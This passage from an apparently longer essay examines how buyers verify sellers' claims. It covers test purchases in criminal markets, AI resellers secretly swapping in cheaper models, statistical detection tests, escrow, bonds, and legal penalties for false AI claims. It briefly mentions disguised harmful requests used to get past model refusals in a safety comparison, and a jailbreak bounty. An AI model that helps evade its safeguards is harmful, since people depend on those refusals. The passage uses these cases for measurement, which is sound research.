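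Ciancaglini and Sancho describe many copycats using the WormGPT name. One is a website that claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they had not been able to confirm. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on a study of criminal forums, which found that many AI products were resold access to mainstream models and that customers complained about quality and services that soon disappeared. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes how resellers of ordinary AI services can also mislead customers about the underlying model.

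AI may be useful to criminals even when adverts for criminal chatbots are exaggerated. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages and found that criminals who used AI mostly chose mainstream products over ones built for crime. At that point AI had not made hacking much easier for beginners, but it was already changing automated work such as running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Testing the products sold in criminal markets would miss most of this.

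### Where test purchases mislead

Most of these studies involved few sellers. If a share *f* of sellers are rippers and a researcher buys from *n* of them at random, the chance that every one delivers is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With five sellers and *f* at 45%, that chance is still 5%, so five good purchases can't rule out a market in which nearly half the sellers are rippers. It takes about 30 good purchases in a row to rule out a share above 10%. In the study of account hijackers, eight services accepted the job and three of them were frauds. Even if these services were a random sample of the market, that result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

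Test purchases are rarely a random sample. Australian police chose sellers for operational reasons they did not share with Barratt and colleagues, and may have chosen unusual ones.

Sellers who recognise a tester can distort the result in either direction. The seller of a criminal chatbot called DarkBERT became alarmed and refused to sell when Lin and colleagues asked about its capabilities and performance, as a careful buyer would. If genuine sellers are warier than rippers, a study will overestimate the share of fakes. Suppose a market has ten genuine sellers and ten rippers, and half the genuine sellers refuse to deal with a suspected researcher. The researcher then buys from five genuine sellers and ten rippers, and estimates the share of rippers at 67% instead of 50%. A seller who spots a tester could also send better goods than usual.

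A good first delivery may not predict the next one. Police bought heroin twice from the same advert, a month apart, and the first sample was 73% pure and the second 18%. An unexpected rise in purity could kill someone who took the same dose each time. Mirian and colleagues hired service E again after it had succeeded, and saw no attack the second time. Buying again under a new name, as they did, shows whether a seller treats different customers alike, but not what happens to a returning customer who has learned to trust the seller and places a larger order. To test that, researchers would have to keep one identity going for months and risk more money.

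Researchers also can't buy from sellers who don't answer, or who deal only with people they know. If Herley and Florêncio were right that criminals with reliable partners trade away from open channels, test purchases will tend to miss the most dependable sellers. Using only targets the researchers own narrows the test further. Mirian and colleagues had Google's permission to test attacks on Gmail, but the hacking services also offered to break into accounts at Russian email providers, usually for less money. They may have been better at breaking into those accounts.

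## Test purchases of AI services

Someone who pays for an AI model often can't tell whether the promised model or a cheaper one wrote the answer, because both write fluently, whereas someone who hires an account hijacker can see whether the account opened. Model substitution, which means answering with a different model from the one the seller promised, can be very profitable. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for its GPT-6 Luna.

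Customers who buy from resellers are especially exposed. Many have little choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in every country and official prices can be too high for students and small laboratories. Some turn to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to a named model without disclosing where the answers come from. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software sends prompts to a model and gets answers back.)

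*Real Money, Fake Models* traced shadow APIs through the code that researchers publish with their papers. Of 92 projects from two leading 2024 conferences that used language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared in peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed before the researchers finished writing.

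### Making the purchase

The buyer needs something to compare the service with. For a closed model, this is the developer's official API. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it can be a copy the buyer runs on their own computers.

As in the criminal markets, the buyer should pose as an ordinary customer. The shadow API study did not contact the sellers, in case that changed how they behaved. Resellers can read and alter everything that passes through them, so the prompts should contain nothing confidential.

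Asking a model its name doesn't verify which model a reseller is providing. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models usually did. The reseller also controls the model name that accompanies each answer.

A better test uses questions that the promised model answers correctly and cheaper models get wrong. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried 96 candidate questions on the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and on three cheaper models, then chose 25 for each of the two expensive models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts so obscure that the model barely gets them right, along with mistakes it makes every time. A substitute tends to make different mistakes. These questions look like ordinary requests and take little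 effort to replace, so a reseller can't easily keep a list of them.

Wu and colleagues then bought access from 20 resellers. They sent each question five times to the reseller and five times to the official API, and hid the source of the answers from reviewers. Nine of the 20 resellers had accuracy on at least one model far enough below the official version's to be flagged. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 got 70% right, compared with 99% for the official version. The flagged resellers included seven of the ten that undercut official prices and two of the ten that didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

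They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model, collecting new answers from the official API in case its model had changed. Seven combinations gained or lost a flag. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official version in the first round but scored 25 points lower in the second. It sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not happened yet and sometimes answered correctly, as if some requests were going to a model with older knowledge. But at least three of the seven changes were small differences that crossed the threshold, and nobody measured how often the official API would fail a comparison with itself.

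A buyer can use the same purchase to check the bill, which Artola Velasco and colleagues had shown is easy to inflate. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official API reported 36 input tokens and three resellers reported about 4,400. The resellers may have added long hidden instructions or reported a false number. One of the three let customers see their balance, and it charged for the extra tokens.

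### What three shadow APIs supplied

*Real Money, Fake Models* tested eight models from each of three popular shadow APIs between September and December 2025. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the shadow APIs. Its score on a legal reasoning test was 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs than through the official one.

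Other endpoints came much closer to the official APIs. One service averaged less than three points below them on science and mathematics, while another scored about 40 points lower on competition mathematics with two reasoning models. As with the criminal chatbots, price did not predict accuracy.

Shadow APIs made models look safer in some tests and less safe in others. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a safety researcher who used them would have underestimated the danger. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one shadow API. Both scores are low, but a researcher who used that shadow API would have reported twice the official score.

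To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one claimed. Three more matched the claimed model, but poorly.

*Real Money, Fake Models* distinguishes between differences in behaviour, evidence of substitution and proof of intent. A low score shows that a service behaves differently from the official one, but not why. The researchers claim evidence of substitution only when the replies match a particular other model, and they treat even that as probabilistic. They call it a deceptive model claim when a service sells an endpoint under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another. The term describes the mismatch, not the operator's intent. A reseller might unknowingly pass on a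 substitute from its own supplier, like the drug sellers who had no way to measure purity.

Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, even though its medical score had fallen by more than half. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned down to save money. If so, the services didn't substitute another model, but customers still got much less than they had paid for.

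The 45.83% is the share of endpoints that failed the fingerprint test, not the share that cheated. Two of the 11 failures were "mini" models whose fingerprints matched those of their larger, more expensive counterparts, a swap that would have cost the seller money. GPT-5 from two services matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but lost only 2 to 8 points on competition mathematics, where a model that small should have done far worse. Those services may have used a model other than GPT-5, but it probably wasn't GLM-4-9B.

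Estimates of the tool's error rate also vary widely. When the researchers tried it on services they had built, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, or about one in 24. Fang and colleagues, who have a rival method to promote, found that it failed 5 of 16 honest endpoints, or seven to eight in 24. When they varied hidden instructions and other settings, it failed the genuine model in 19 of 30 trials. All eight official models passed in the shadow API study, which counts in the tool's favour, but nobody outside the shadow APIs knows what settings those services used.

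### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Two models can be equally accurate and still answer differently, so an accuracy test can miss the difference between them. A two-sample test instead compares all the answers from one service with all the answers from another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test based on how often answers agree.

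Suppose a buyer repeatedly asks a model to pick 3 or 7. The promised model picks 7 in 80% of cases, and a cheaper model picks 7 half the time. Two answers from the promised model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the cheaper model agree with probability 0.5, as do one answer from each model. The test adds the two rates of agreement within a model and subtracts twice the rate between them, which gives 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both services ran the same model, the result would be close to 0. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the buyer shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and counts how often the piles differ by at least as much.

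Gao and colleagues test whether an endpoint serves the original model by comparing passages of text from the two, position by position. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's version. Some of these differed as much as another model would have. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and its code is public, so others can repeat the test.

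Miao and colleagues use prompts much like the one in the example, asking for a letter, a number or a colour. Their test reliably told 16 models apart. It takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for the four models they priced.

Both tests can wrongly flag an honest reseller that adds its own instructions or changes the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. When Miao and colleagues changed such settings but kept the same model, even some minor changes triggered frequent flags. Fang and colleagues report that the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials with varied settings, while their own method flagged none.

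Quantization can also escape detection. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish a quantized model's text from the original's, but it did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were usually too similar to tell the two models apart.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A reseller can reduce its risk of getting caught by swapping the model for only some requests. If it sends 20% of them to the cheaper model in the example, buyers will get the answer 7 in 74% of cases instead of 80%. The distance shrinks with the square of the share swapped, so it falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, and the buyer would need about 25 times as many answers to detect the swap. When Cai and colleagues tested a mix in which a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version of Llama, the two-sample test flagged it about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

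Test questions, or probes, work better when a substitute model is likely to get them wrong. If the reseller swaps 20% of requests and each probe detects a swap perfectly, a single probe has an 80% chance of passing, and 14 independent probes have about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of all passing. Detecting smaller shares takes many more probes.

| Share of requests swapped | Perfect probes needed for a 95% chance of catching a swap |
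|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Real probes are less reliable. Suppose the substitute fails half of them and the genuine model fails 5%. A single failure is then weak evidence of substitution, since the genuine model would fail at least one of 14 probes about half the time. The buyer has to compare failure rates, which would be 5% for an honest reseller and 14% for one that swaps a fifth of its requests. To catch the dishonest reseller 95% of the time and accuse the honest one no more than 5% of the time, the buyer needs about 110 probes, flagging any reseller with ten or more failures.

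The probes must also be independent. If a reseller gives the cheaper model to one customer in five instead of one request in five, all the probes from a single account go to the same model. Fourteen probes from that account would then have an 80% chance of missing the substitution, so the buyer would need several accounts.

The smallest share of substituted answers that published tests can detect depends on the substitute model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the share had to reach 15% to 55% before their method detected it 95% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the change only 4% of the time, but it always detected the same share of answers from two other cheap models.

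*API-TAIL* (2026) does better by using a copy of the promised model to measure how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as temperature, then counts the answers that still look unusual. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It almost never detected swaps to one earlier version of the promised model at the provider's default settings. The method needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6.

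### What a purchase cannot reach

A provider that recognises testers can treat them differently. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare incoming prompts with well-known benchmarks, send the matches to the genuine model, and send the rest to a cheaper one. Newly written questions make this harder, but an account that asks for a random number 50 times still stands out. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends mixing checks into normal use, daily or every few thousand requests. This also helps catch a provider that behaves well only for new customers.

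When the developer of a closed model is also the seller, the buyer has nothing independent to compare the service with. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the service's answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the one promised. Cryptographic proof of which model answered would help, but only if the provider cooperates.

Even a perfect match with the official API shows only that the reseller supplies the same service as the developer. Checking whether the model can do what the developer claims requires testing the capability itself. Test purchases are also limited to models that are on sale. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, ordinary customers had no way to test its claims about the model's hacking ability. They also can't test unreleased models, special versions that developers send to leaderboards, or systems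 that developers' staff use internally.

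## Escrow, bonds and legal penalties

Mirian and colleagues paid one account hijacker twice and got nothing. Discovering the fraud did not get their money back. Sellers have less reason to exaggerate if a false claim costs them more than it earns. With escrow, a seller who makes a false claim risks losing the payment. With a bond, the seller also puts up some of its own money and forfeits it if the claim is false. Criminals have to rely on private arrangements like these, while courts and regulators can also penalize AI companies.

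### Escrow on a criminal forum

ReliaQuest, a security company, describes how a deal works on Exploit and XSS, two Russian-language crime forums:

1. The buyer and seller agree on terms, fill in a form and contact the guarantor, a senior member of the forum who acts as the third party.
2. The buyer sends the money to the guarantor.
3. The seller delivers the goods, and the buyer checks them.
4. If they match the terms, the buyer tells the guarantor to pay the seller.
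5. If they don't, the buyer can open an arbitration case, and a senior member of the forum hears both sides and makes a ruling.

The guarantor charges 3% to 10%, depending on the amount, the goods and the risk, and keeps the fee even if the deal falls through. Using a guarantor is usually optional, but sellers who refuse one look suspicious. According to the second article in a series by the security company Sophos, some forums ban these sellers.

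In the first article in the series, *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, Wixey found that moderators arbitrating complaints typically give the accused 24 hours to reply, then decide the case on chat logs, screenshots and payment records. Repayment is rare. The usual outcome is a ban, but some banned sellers paid a new registration fee and started again under another name. Over about a year, members of Exploit, XSS and a third forum filed 588 complaints that named a sum, ranging from $2 to $160,000 and totaling $2.5 million. These are allegations, and moderators later banned some of the accusers for fraud too.

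A guarantor can also steal. In March 2020 a representative of REvil, a group that extorted money from companies by locking their files, complained that a guarantor called AD0 had failed to pass on or return $170,000. Over several years AD0 had become one of the most trusted guarantors on the Russian-language forums. REvil's representative accused AD0 of gambling the money on exchange rates, and AD0 did not deny owing it. Two forums, Exploit and XSS, suspended AD0. XSS lifted its ban after AD0 repaid the first $45,000, but Exploit made its ban permanent. AD0 repaid the full amount by June, so the threat of exclusion worked to some extent.

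Some German-language forums prevent this kind of theft with multi-signature payment. The buyer puts the money in a shared wallet. The buyer, the seller and the guarantor each hold one key, and moving the money takes two. If the deal goes well, the buyer and seller release the payment together. In a dispute, the guarantor sides with one of them.

| Arrangement | Who can take the money before the buyer has checked the goods |
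|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The seller |
| Ordinary escrow | The guarantor |
| Multi-signature payment | Any two of the three, acting together |

### Prices and sales with and without escrow

Sellers have reasons to dislike escrow. They wait longer for their money, the cryptocurrency may lose value in the meantime, and a dishonest buyer may deny that the goods arrived. Many drug markets therefore let sellers ask for early release, where they get the money when the customer places the order.

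Sellers who receive payment early instead of through escrow charge slightly less. *Uncertainty and risk* (Munksgaard and Tzanetakis, 2022) compares asking prices on the drug market Silk Road 3.1. With full early release, cannabis was about 6% cheaper than with escrow, heroin 3% and cocaine 1%. For a gram of cannabis, this lowered the price from $13 to $12.30 at most.

If escrow protects buyers completely and they care only about the average outcome, a 6% discount would compensate them for a 6% chance of losing their payment, or a smaller chance if the drugs are worth more to them than the price. That is far below the 80% share of rippers in Herley and Florêncio's illustration. But the sellers who ask for early release may be the ones buyers already trust, and they may offer a discount simply because they want their money sooner.

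Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, analysed 466,714 sales on AlphaBay, where about 80% of listings used escrow. They expected that escrow might attract customers, but when they compared listings by the same seller in the same month, those with escrow made about 5.4 fewer sales each, against an average of about 15. For orders above about $1,100, escrow was associated with more sales. Prices did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for the type and quantity of the drug.

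They argue that escrow gets in the way of trust between regular traders. Customers left warmer reviews after paying in advance, and escrow reduced sales most for sellers with many good ratings. Another possible explanation is that sellers dropped escrow for goods they already expected to sell well. Large orders are different because a seller might think one big theft is worth losing a good reputation. Neither study recorded how often buyers were cheated, so they can't show how much fraud escrow prevents.

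### When the operators run off with the deposits

On most drug markets the operators hold the escrow, and they sometimes take it all and disappear. Moeller, Munksgaard and Demant (2017), in *Flow My FE the Vendor Said*, compare such thefts to robbery, and a seller's failure to deliver to an ordinary rip-off. Malwarebytes' *Wall Street Market reported to have exit scammed* (2019) reports a loss of about $12 million at one market, Evolution, in 2015. Before disappearing, operators often freeze payments and blame technical difficulties.

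Suppose buyers pay $1 million a day into escrow, each payment stays there for ten days, and the market charges 5%. The market's operators hold $10 million at any time and earn $50,000 a day, so they would need 200 days of honest trading to earn what they could steal today. The figure is the same for a market ten times the size, because deposits and fees grow together. The operators' decision depends on whether they expect to last another 200 days. They have more reason to stay honest when holding times are shorter, fees are higher, or they expect to stay in business longer.

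Wall Street Market, which had about 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers, seems to fit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace with Over 1 Million*, the operators took about $11 million from escrow and user accounts in April 2019, as police in several countries were closing in. Sellers found on 16 April that they could not collect their money, and German police arrested three men a week later. The market had recently gained many new users, which would also have made the deposits unusually large relative to its past earnings.

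If this reading is right, police pressure makes escrow less reliable even before the police act. When they do act, honest customers can also lose their deposits. The FBI took $3.6 million when it seized the original Silk Road, according to IDPC's *Trust in the crypto-drug markets* (2017), and traders grew wary of escrow afterwards.

### Huione Guarantee and its successors

The largest criminal escrow services have served online fraudsters, who need to buy goods and services from strangers. One of these, Huione Guarantee, operated through the messaging app Telegram. Its customers bought things ranging from SIM cards to the laundering of stolen money, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. A sister company, Huione Pay, moved money for customers while asking few questions about who they were.

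In May 2025 Telegram removed Huione Guarantee's channels. The service first said it would continue private escrow, then closed completely and told its merchants to move to another service, Tudou Guarantee (CryptoPotato, *Tudou Guarantee Emerges as Key Successor After Huione Darknet Shutdown*). Huione had already bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Tudou closed in January 2026, after handling about $12 billion over its lifetime. Its operators returned merchants' deposits instead of keeping them. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that they had refunded more than $130 million since the start of the year, including about $18 million on a single day. Their reasons are not publicly known, but they may have hoped to trade again under another name or feared merchants who knew where to find them.

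Three rivals then each claimed to have acquired Tudou, according to Flare's *The Tudou Succession*, but much of its trade went to a fourth service, Xinbi Guarantee. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says Xinbi has processed more than $24 billion since about 2022. CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* concludes that this market doesn't depend on any single platform. Merchants seem able to move their business within weeks, which limits what a closure achieves and means guarantors have to treat merchants well to keep them. The people defrauded by the merchants' customers, however, get no protection.

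### Paying for AI by results

Escrow works only if the buyer can check the quality before the payment is released. Drug buyers can weigh a parcel in time to complain, but they can't measure its purity, which is what sellers have exaggerated. Escrow also needs an arbiter who can judge disputes, which is hard to do from screenshots. The arbiter must earn more by being honest than by stealing the deposit or taking a bribe.

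An AI contract can meet these conditions if the claim is specific enough. For the earlier claim that a model fixes at least 70% of 200 bugs, the customer could pay into escrow, a tester both sides accept would run the model on the bugs, and the developer would get the money if the score reached an agreed pass mark. The pass mark should be a little below the claim, since a model that fixes exactly 70% in the long run would score under 70% almost half the time. With a pass mark of 65%, that model would fail only about 5% of the time, while a model that fixes 60% would still pass about 9% of the time. Paying in proportion to the score would avoid disputes over one or two bugs.

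The tester should keep the test questions secret from the developer and get the same fee whatever the result, as the forum guarantors do. But a tester who hopes for more work from the developer still has a reason to be lenient, so the customer should have an equal say in choosing the tester.

Some companies already charge by results, usually without escrow. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin at 99 cents for each customer question it resolved. This puts some of the risk on Intercom, which is paid only for resolved questions. But Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help, and some of the customers who leave will have given up. Intercom also does the counting, so buyers should check a sample of conversations themselves.

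This kind of contract doesn't suit results that take years to appear or never do. A developer could agree to wait a month for payment while a customer tests a coding tool, but it couldn't realistically wait for proof that no terrorist will ever get past the safeguards.

### Bonds and insurance

A bond can remain in place after the sale. Some drug markets require one from new sellers, but it is often small. AlphaBay's was $300, while the average listing in Andrei and colleagues' data cost $938, so a seller could gain more than the bond by keeping the payment for one undelivered order. A bond that size mostly discourages dishonest sellers from repeatedly opening new accounts.

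A larger bond could separate true claims from false ones. Suppose that a developer makes $50,000 profit on a contract and forfeits $100,000 if its model fails an agreed test. As in the earlier example, models with the claimed capability fail 10% of the time and models without it fail 80% of the time. The bond costs a truthful developer $10,000 on average, which is less than the profit, and an exaggerating one $80,000, which is more. Any bond between $62,500 and $500,000 would have this effect. A developer's willingness to post the bond would then give a customer some evidence that its claim is true, before anybody ran the test. However, a small, honest developer may not have $100,000 to set aside.

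Performance bonds are routine in construction, where a third party pays if the builder doesn't finish the job. They are still mostly an idea for claims about what AI models can do. The closest thing in use may be a bounty, which a developer pays to anyone who refutes a safety claim. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past its safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions. An unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence of safety if skilled attackers can earn more elsewhere or would rather keep a working method to themselves.

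The German insurer Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018, paying out when a model falls short of an agreed level. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a similar policy in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. An insurer that believes an exaggerated claim loses money, so it has good reason to test the model before setting a price. A low premium set after such testing gives customers better evidence than the developer's word.

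But insurance can make a developer careless, since someone else pays for its failures. Insurers deal with this by leaving part of the loss with the developer or raising the premium after a claim. They also need data on past losses to set a price, and they have some for chatbot errors but none for disasters that have never happened. Some insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks, and since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

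### When a legal penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated the decision to break the law as a calculation. Suppose a company gains *G* from a false claim and faces a penalty *F* with probability *q*. If it cares only about average profit, the penalty deters it when *qF* is greater than *G*. A false claim worth $10 million with a 5% chance of detection needs a penalty above $200 million. If the court also takes back the gain, the company keeps *G* only with probability 1 − *q*, so the penalty only has to satisfy *qF* > (1 − *q*)*G*, which in this example means a penalty above $190 million.

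American regulators have brought several cases over false AI claims, but the penalties were mostly small. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, fined two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely saying that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and claiming forecasts it could not back up. If regulators catch one such claim in ten, a fine of $225,000 by itself deters only companies that would gain less than $22,500. Legal fees and embarrassment also discourage false claims, but they would have to be severe to deter a company that stood to gain much more.

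In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people still had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition. Penalties in general have this weakness, because a failing company may have the most to gain from exaggeration and the least to lose from a fine. A bond collects the money earlier, while the company still has it.

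The threat of prison applies even to people whose companies have run out of money. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, the AI completed effectively none of the purchases on its own, and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

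The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of text, according to the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing measured 53% on general-purpose writing, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that the tool had been trained almost entirely on academic writing, so the mistake was to claim that accuracy for all text.

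The final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". This requirement is useful because the FTC can enforce it without showing that the company knew its claim was false. But under the law it used against Workado, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order. A company that has never been under an order therefore risks little by exaggerating once.

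In both the SEC and FTC cases, somebody could compare the claim with what the product did. Workado's tool was on sale, so a buyer could test it on ordinary text in an afternoon. Such test purchases raise the probability of detection, *q*, and doubling *q* deters as much as doubling the fine.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it lets a regulator see what a developer knew when it made a claim, which customers cannot do.

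### Whether the law reaches understatement

All of the completed cases concern companies that claimed too much, but the same laws can apply to some understatement. A developer that tells customers its model can't help anyone build a weapon, when its own tests suggest otherwise, has understated a capability and overstated safety. The FTC could treat that as deception if it affected what people bought. Investors have also sued over understatement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders complained that they had sold their shares for too little because their company denied being in merger talks, and the US Supreme Court let the case continue.

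Developers are harder to punish for silence than for misleading statements. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure that saying nothing does not break the main rule against misleading investors, although telling a half-truth does. A developer that never mentions a worrying test result may therefore be legally safer than one that describes it misleadingly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with dangerous capabilities more directly. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The wording covers exaggerating the risk as well as understating it, so in principle a developer could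 break the law by inventing a danger to impress customers. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which makes it harder for them to say nothing at all.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who take in at least $1.4 million a day. A false statement that brought a profitable release forward by a few days could be worth making even if the developer were certain to get caught.

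Violations would also be hard to prove, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer tests a model with one attempt per question and no tools, gets a low score, and reports it accurately. The developer can say that it chose a standard method. The attorney general would need evidence that the developer knew a better test would have given a higher score, such as internal messages or an unpublished result.

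Outsiders are unlikely to supply that evidence. Someone who buys a coding tool that can't code will complain, but few people will ever notice that a model could do more than its safety report said. Employees may notice, and SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report violations. That protection may deter understatement more than the fine does, because those employees are often the only people who have seen both the published score and the ones the developer left out.

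## Reputation and how it is faked

A seller that lies can lose customers, which costs it money even when no court, guarantor or bond is involved. A good track record can be evidence of honesty because a seller with one has something to lose by cheating. But it stands to lose only the future business that depends on that record, and some sellers have faked their records.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller earns a profit of *h* in each period it stays honest. It could cheat once for an extra gain of *G*, but its customers would find out by the next period and never come back. A profit in the next period is worth only *d* times as much as the same profit today. The discount factor *d* is less than 1 because people prefer to have money sooner and because the seller may be out of business by then.

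A seller who cheats gives up future profits worth *dh* + *d*²*h* + *d*³*h* + …, or *dh*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if this is at least *G*. With *h* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the seller stays honest unless it could gain more than 90 by cheating. With *d* = 0.5, the limit is only 10. Sellers who expect to leave the market soon have a low *d*, so they will cheat for much smaller gains, even if they have behaved well for years.

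Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a higher price can keep sellers honest. If competition pushes the price down to cost, *h* is zero and the seller loses nothing when its customers leave. This may help explain why the AI resellers that Wu and colleagues flagged mostly undercut official prices, although some may have been cheap because they were already cheating. A high price proves little by itself, since a ripper can charge it too. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the higher price repays honest sellers for the cost of building a reputation.

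Customers often take longer than one period to notice. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. If customers take *k* periods to notice and the seller gains *G* in each, honesty pays only when *G* is at most *d*ᵏ*h*/(1 − *d*ᵏ). The table shows this limit for *h* = 10.

| Periods before customers find out | Limit when *d* = 0.9 | Limit when *d* = 0.5 |
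|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 | Almost 0 |

Some customers never find out they were cheated. If a single act of cheating has only a 10% chance of being discovered, the first limit in the table falls from 90 to 9.

### What a good rating is worth

If reputation works this way, customers should pay more to sellers who have one. *Breaking the Ice*, by Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues, cites an eBay experiment in which an experienced seller offered identical goods from an established account and a new one. Buyers paid the established account 8% more. In *Order without Law* (2017), Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten found something similar among drug sellers. Those with better ratings charged more and sold faster, according to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute.

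Sellers with good ratings may also have better drugs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when one of the two largest drug markets suddenly vanished. Its sellers moved elsewhere and had to start with new ratings. Their prices fell by up to 9%, then recovered along with the ratings in about three months. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculated that sellers whom buyers could identify as good earned $1,650 more a week.

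These figures give a rough idea of what a drug seller risks by cheating. Suppose a seller caught cheating can return under a new name and rebuild their rating in three months. They lose at most 13 weeks of the extra income, or about $21,000, so stealing more than that would pay. A seller who can't rebuild may not lose much more than a year of the extra income, or about $86,000, because drug markets rarely last longer than a year (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020, *Reputation transferability across contexts*).

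Good ratings don't always raise prices. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of earlier research in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. In the paper's own data on 10,465 drug deals on one market, ratings raised prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription pills. Buyers can recognise a pill from its markings and packaging, so they depend less on the seller's reputation.

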